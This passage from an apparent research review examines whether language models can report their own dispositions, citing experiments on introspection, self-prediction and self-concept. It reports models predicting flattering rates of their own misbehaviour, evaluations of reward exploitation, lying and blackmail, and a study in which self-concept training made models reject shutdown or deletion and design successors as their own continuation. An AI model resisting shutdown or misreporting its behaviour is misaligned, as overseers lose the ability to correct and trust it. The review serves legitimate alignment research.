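The small adapters give the most direct evidence on whether the coupling is general. Neither checkpoint had seen the new characters, and the adapters learned only from choices. On the late checkpoint, the models in the final sample reported the new preferences with a faithfulness above 0.9, while the same training on the early checkpoint produced a faithfulness below 0.3. The late checkpoint seems to contain something that lets the model report new preferences, as we would expect if a single pathway can report any preference that reaches it.

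The pairs met those thresholds partly because the team selected for them. It kept a pair only if it met both thresholds, both models had a decision performance of at least 0.9, and at least 90% of each model's reports were in a valid format. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because two unrelated lists of five numbers have a correlation above 0.9 only about 2% of the time. The team would have needed roughly 1,700 characters to find 32 that passed this filter by chance. However, the filtered results don't show how often the late checkpoint failed to report a new character.

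Atkinson and colleagues also repeated the similarity analysis without the filters, using 10 randomly selected pairs. The difference was 0.21 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.33), close to the original 0.26, so the finding about shared weights doesn't depend on the filters. This check doesn't show how accurately the unselected models reported their preferences.

The late checkpoint might help because it contains a better reporting pathway, or because it causes the new adapters to store preferences in layers that an existing pathway can already use. Reports peak at layer 38 in both groups, which favors the second explanation. In either case, the new content doesn't seem to need a new coupling.

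The same components could produce a model's reports about Macbeth's taste in condos and Thor's taste in refrigerators, even though nobody would expect a vector for the first to change reports about the second. The same might be true of reports about risk and insecure code, but nobody has compared the weights that models use to produce them.

A more serious problem is that every faithful model in the main comparison used the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one used the early checkpoint. The 32 pairs show that the result holds for many characters, but they involve only two underlying models. The greater similarity might come from a change during the extra training that had nothing to do with faithfulness.

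The team's comparison within a single model avoids this problem. The early checkpoint reported some of its 100 original characters much more accurately than others, so they tested whether the two tasks shared more weights for the characters it reported more accurately. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The overlap in weights therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between characters.

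The weak correlation may partly reflect noise in the faithfulness scores, which are based on five numbers per character. The analysis also used the large adapter trained on all 100 characters at once, so much of what it measured may concern the general task rather than one character's preferences. But it is the only check that holds the model fixed, and its result is much weaker than the difference between the two groups. Atkinson and colleagues call the result "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding".

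The scores also overlap too much to judge an individual model. Their standard deviation was 0.26 among the faithful models and 0.10 among the unfaithful ones. If the faithful scores followed a normal distribution, about one faithful model in six would score below the unfaithful average. The team suggests that some of these models might report their preferences correctly without relying on the decision process.

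### How general the shared pathway could be

Hotels, condos and washing machines are not separate domains in the way that risk-taking and insecure code are. Every choice involves two products with five numerical attributes, and every report consists of five numbers between −100 and 100. A pathway that produces all of these reports could therefore be specific to consumer preferences, or even to this format.

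The reports are also about characters. The prompt tells the model to imagine that it is Prometheus choosing a hotel, then asks how heavily "you" weighted each attribute. An accurate answer might draw on stored knowledge about Prometheus, much as a model trained on both its own choices and Alice's can describe each of them. Asking the question in the third person ("How much does Prometheus care about noise?") would help show whether the first-person framing matters. If the two answers used the same weights, the pathway would be a way to report anyone's preferences and would not require a self-model.

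The pairs of checkpoints offer a good way to test whether the link extends beyond consumer choices. Researchers could train small adapters for risk-taking, insecure code and a harmless writing habit on both the early and late checkpoints, using only examples of the behavior and no character names, and then ask the models to describe themselves in ordinary language. If all three behaviors were easier to report on the late checkpoint, practice with consumer choices would have improved access to a pathway that serves very different kinds of behavior. If only new shopping preferences became easier to report, the pathway would work across characters and products but only for this kind of decision.

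## Whether models' self-knowledge carries over between kinds of behavior

If a model has a single self-model, it should predict its own behavior in many domains, and more accurately than it predicts the behavior of other models. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model, by comparing its predictions with what it then does. The results so far give little support to a general self-model, but most come from ordinary chat models, which lack the one strong habit that narrow fine-tuning creates.

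### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard design in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned one model, M1, to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and a different model, M2, to predict M1's responses from records of M1's behavior. If M1's knowledge of itself came only from such records, M2 should predict M1 equally well, but M1 did better. When the team changed M1's behavior, M1's predictions changed to match. They took these results as evidence that M1 has privileged access, meaning information about itself that is not available to an outside observer. They found M1's advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

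M1's advantage has a simpler explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so one may predict itself better for reasons unrelated to introspection. M1 can also begin to process the hypothetical prompt as if it were answering it, and base its prediction on the result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, without explicit awareness of how it processes them. Such access could work in every domain without the model storing a description of itself.

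Later tests often found that models had no advantage in reporting on themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how a model would behave if a prompt were different. Each model learned to judge claims about itself in one run and about the other model in another. The training improved predictions on new cases, including prompts from a different source, but models trained on each other did just as well as models trained on themselves. In a study of grammar, models' judgments of sentences matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

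### A test across nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a much broader test in *Strangers to Themselves*. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, knowledge, giving in to a user's objections, exploiting a scoring rule, lying under pressure, misuse of tools, two behaviors of an airline service agent, and harmful actions such as blackmail. They tested six small to mid-size models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without reasoning.

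Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0 on this test because it predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject.

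Blandfort and Pawar varied what the model could see and whom the question was about. The table shows average correlations with the tested model's behavior.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

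Showing the model the test questions improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The average behavior of the other models, which requires no questions, predicted the target model's behavior even better, with a correlation of 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions about itself with every model's behavior. The predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior.

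These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. The two researchers therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior other models do not share:

share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach despite noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for the airline agent's policy violations.

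However, the airline evaluations had only seven test conditions, and two unrelated lists of seven numbers typically correlate at about 0.4, positive or negative. Demographic bias is a better case, because the models also differ a lot and there were 33 conditions. There, predictions about the model itself and predictions about AI agents in general each had a correlation of 0.26 when the model saw the test questions.

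After accounting for the other models' average behavior, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated with its own behavior at 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation could come from self-knowledge, or from the model noticing something in the questions that the other models' behavior did not reflect.

Asking models about themselves mainly made their predictions more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but no self-model. They found no clear improvement in the frontier models, but the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a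 modest one.

Their conclusion applies less directly to models fine-tuned for risk or insecure code. The correlations test whether a model knows on which subjects it behaves badly, whereas a model that calls itself a risk-taker is describing its overall tendency. A model could know that it gives in more often than most and still score 0 by predicting the same rate for every subject. The tested models also had no newly trained habit to report. The results are therefore compatible with the link between risky choices and risk-seeking self-descriptions, but they make it less likely that this link comes from a general ability to describe themselves that models already have.

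### Training models on their own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether training could create this ability. They gave four models the same kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 examples of predicting a property of a single response, such as its second word. They then measured the models' self-reports on some of the original evaluations.

| Model | Correct predictions about single responses | Correlation of self-reports with behavior |
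|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting what they would say to a particular prompt, but hardly better at describing how they tend to behave. The experiment did not compare them with other models trained on the same records, so it confirms that the training works but provides no new evidence about privileged access.

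In another experiment, the models learned to predict how often they would answer "yes" to a group of questions about behavior and attitudes. The team used these rates to calculate how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". On 40 categories left out of training, the correlation between the predicted and actual gaps rose from 0.46 to 0.93 in Llama and from −0.17 to 0.72 in DeepSeek. Self-report can therefore generalize to new topics when the form of the question stays the same.

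This training generalized much less to other kinds of behavior. The correlation between Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias and its behavior rose by 0.41. But Gemma had also become more like other models, which made it easier to predict from their average, and subtracting that effect leaves a gain of 0.29. The adjusted gain was positive in all four models, though Llama and Qwen failed the paper's reliability filter for this evaluation. The training did not consistently improve self-reports about knowledge or about giving in to users. Training in reporting consumer preferences and the reporting adapters also worked best on material close to their training.

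Fine-tuning also changes the behavior that the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a trained model may partly describe how it behaved before fine-tuning. Their results for Qwen2.5-72B fit this warning, since its predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85). Llama's predictions correlated more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74), even though its behavior changed the most. Llama's predictions may be linked to its current behavior, or the training may have moved its behavior closer to the predictions.

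Blandfort and Pawar suggest that transfer is limited because a model's activations contain information about its next response, which training can connect to a prediction. The activations for any one prompt may not represent a rate across many situations, so the model has to memorize it. This hypothesis would help reconcile their results with the risk experiments. Narrow fine-tuning on gambles adds nearly the same vector to the activations for every prompt, so a general tendency is present whenever the model describes itself. An ordinary model's tendency to give in on history questions might have no such vector.

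### Following a rule without listing it

A learned restriction can be hard to report even when the model follows it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One method trained the model to imitate recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and the other rewarded it for leaving them out. Neither training method stated the rule. Agarwal then asked the model about 100 new dishes.

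| Measure | Original model | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when listing what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Includes at least one when listing what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Number of the five it names as ingredients it would avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The original model had no such rule, so its 0.48 did not reflect knowledge that training could destroy. It probably named garlic or butter occasionally because they are common. More importantly, the trained models followed the rule but named almost none of the banned ingredients when asked what they would avoid.

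The drop in the second row suggests why. The training seems to have suppressed the words themselves, so the models mentioned them less even when describing someone else's cooking. But a model has to produce the word "garlic" to report that it avoids garlic. This differs from risk, where training strengthens a concept that the model needs to describe itself accurately. A shared mechanism for behavior and self-report can therefore make self-reports less accurate when training weakens the words they require.

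The models' self-reports were accurate in at least one format. When asked what they would use (first row), which is a self-prediction, the models gave answers that agreed well with the recipes they wrote, 94% to 96% of which contained no banned ingredients. Agarwal also reports that a model predicted its use of individual ingredients with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on each ingredient's overall frequency. But that model avoided garlic only 19% of the time, which is impossible if 94% of its recipes followed the rule. The 87.8% must come from a different model or a different measure of behavior, so it is weak evidence about the models in the table.

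Adding 20 training examples that name all five ingredients did not improve the model's lists of avoided ingredients. Rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients in the first person and including them in the third person also failed, because the model went back to using them almost everywhere. A simple follow-up would be to ask "Do you avoid garlic?", so that the model could report the rule without producing the suppressed word.

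### From self-description to choices

Researchers can also study the link in reverse, by training a model on a self-description and measuring whether its choices change. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on different accounts of what "I" refers to. In one version the model is its weights, and in others it is the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version used 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model is and when it ceases to exist. Another model checked that the dialogues expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

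The team then described a plan to end or replace one of these things while keeping the others, and asked the model whether it approved. In a separate scenario, the plan was to shut down the model and give its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated system. The table shows averages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Change in rejecting the end of that thing (percentage points) | Approves an identical copy | Approves an unrelated system |
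|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 84% | 13% |
| No training | – | 47% | 58% |

The training made the models less likely to resist changes to the other attributes in 14 of 20 comparisons, so it did not make them more protective in general. For instance, models trained to identify with their family were 17 to 35 points less likely to reject changes to any other attribute.

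This pattern suggests separate links, but a self-model could also produce it. If a model represents itself as its weights, it should resist deletion of the weights more than replacement of its goal. The results for copies support this explanation. Models trained to identify with their weights resisted deletion of those weights but usually accepted a shutdown when the same weights would continue elsewhere. A simple association between "weights" and "keep" would not easily explain this difference.

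The models may also be reasoning from a definition they have learned, without using a special representation of themselves. A useful control would be to teach a model the same definition about a fictional AI and ask what that AI should approve. If the answers changed in the same way, general reasoning about identity would be enough to explain the results.

The effects extend across several decisions about the model's future. When Hao and Ho asked models to configure a more capable successor, those that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the original models. But these decisions all involve survival and copying, which the training definitions directly concern. The team did not test whether a changed self-conception affects gambling or coding. The models also only chose among options in hypothetical scenarios,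 and the team trained each version once.

### Searching for a representation of the self

If models stored facts about themselves in a special place, researchers might be able to find it in their activations. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied how Qwen3-32B keeps track of characters described one after another, each with one of 15 traits, such as brave or patient. They trained a probe with several "slots", each of which reads traits from the activations in its own way. One slot specialized in the current character and another in the previous one.

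They then added one turn in which the assistant described itself, with a line such as "I wake at dawn without alarms", and another in which the user did the same. The probe read the assistant's traits from the same slots as the traits of fictional characters, and about as accurately. It had five slots, so it could have used a separate one for self-descriptions if the model stored them differently. The researchers also saw no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-235B.

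This fits the earlier finding that a model trained only on its own risky choices also calls Alice a risk-taker. But in this experiment, the researchers wrote random traits for the assistant into the conversation, and these had no connection to the model's behavior. A model might store such traits as it would for any character, but store dispositions learned in training elsewhere. Running the same comparison on a model fine-tuned to take risks would test this.

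In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found a direction connected with how models talk about themselves. The study asked eight instruction-tuned models questions about themselves with and without the chat template, the fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. With the template, the models denied having feelings or said their abilities were limited in 53% of answers, and claimed experiences in 1%. Without it, denials and stated limits fell to 36%, and claims of experience rose to 15%.

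In three of the models, Maczan derived a steering vector by contrasting answers with and without a disclaimer. With the template on, adding this vector raised the rate of disclaimers by 21 percentage points on average, and subtracting it lowered the rate by about 16. With the template off, adding the vector restored disclaimers to at least their usual rate with the template on. The evidence is weaker for Qwen 2.5 7B, where a random vector of the same length lowered the rate by 25 points, more than the 10-point drop from subtracting the disclaimer vector.

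A direction like this controls how a model talks about itself, but it doesn't contain knowledge of the model. Self-knowledge requires reports that vary with the model's dispositions. Suppose one copy of a model gambles 90% of the time and another 10%, and both answer a question about risk with "As an AI, I have no preferences." If adding a vector made both say "I love taking chances," the second copy's report would be wrong, and a reader could not tell from the reports which copy gambles more. If the vector instead made the first copy call itself bold and the second call itself careful, the reports would be informative. The single vector from the research on reporting adapters works somewhat like the vector in this second case, since it helped different models report different habits.

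A disclaimer prompted by the chat template can hide a disposition that the model would report in another format, so the template's effect does not show that self-reports contain no information. Wang and colleagues left out the chat format in their risk experiments to avoid such disclaimers. If questions about risk prompt more disclaimers than questions about code, self-reports could seem less closely linked to behavior for risk than for code, even if both depend on the same mechanism. Researchers can check for this by asking every question with and without the template, and by measuring how well the reports distinguish models with opposite habits.
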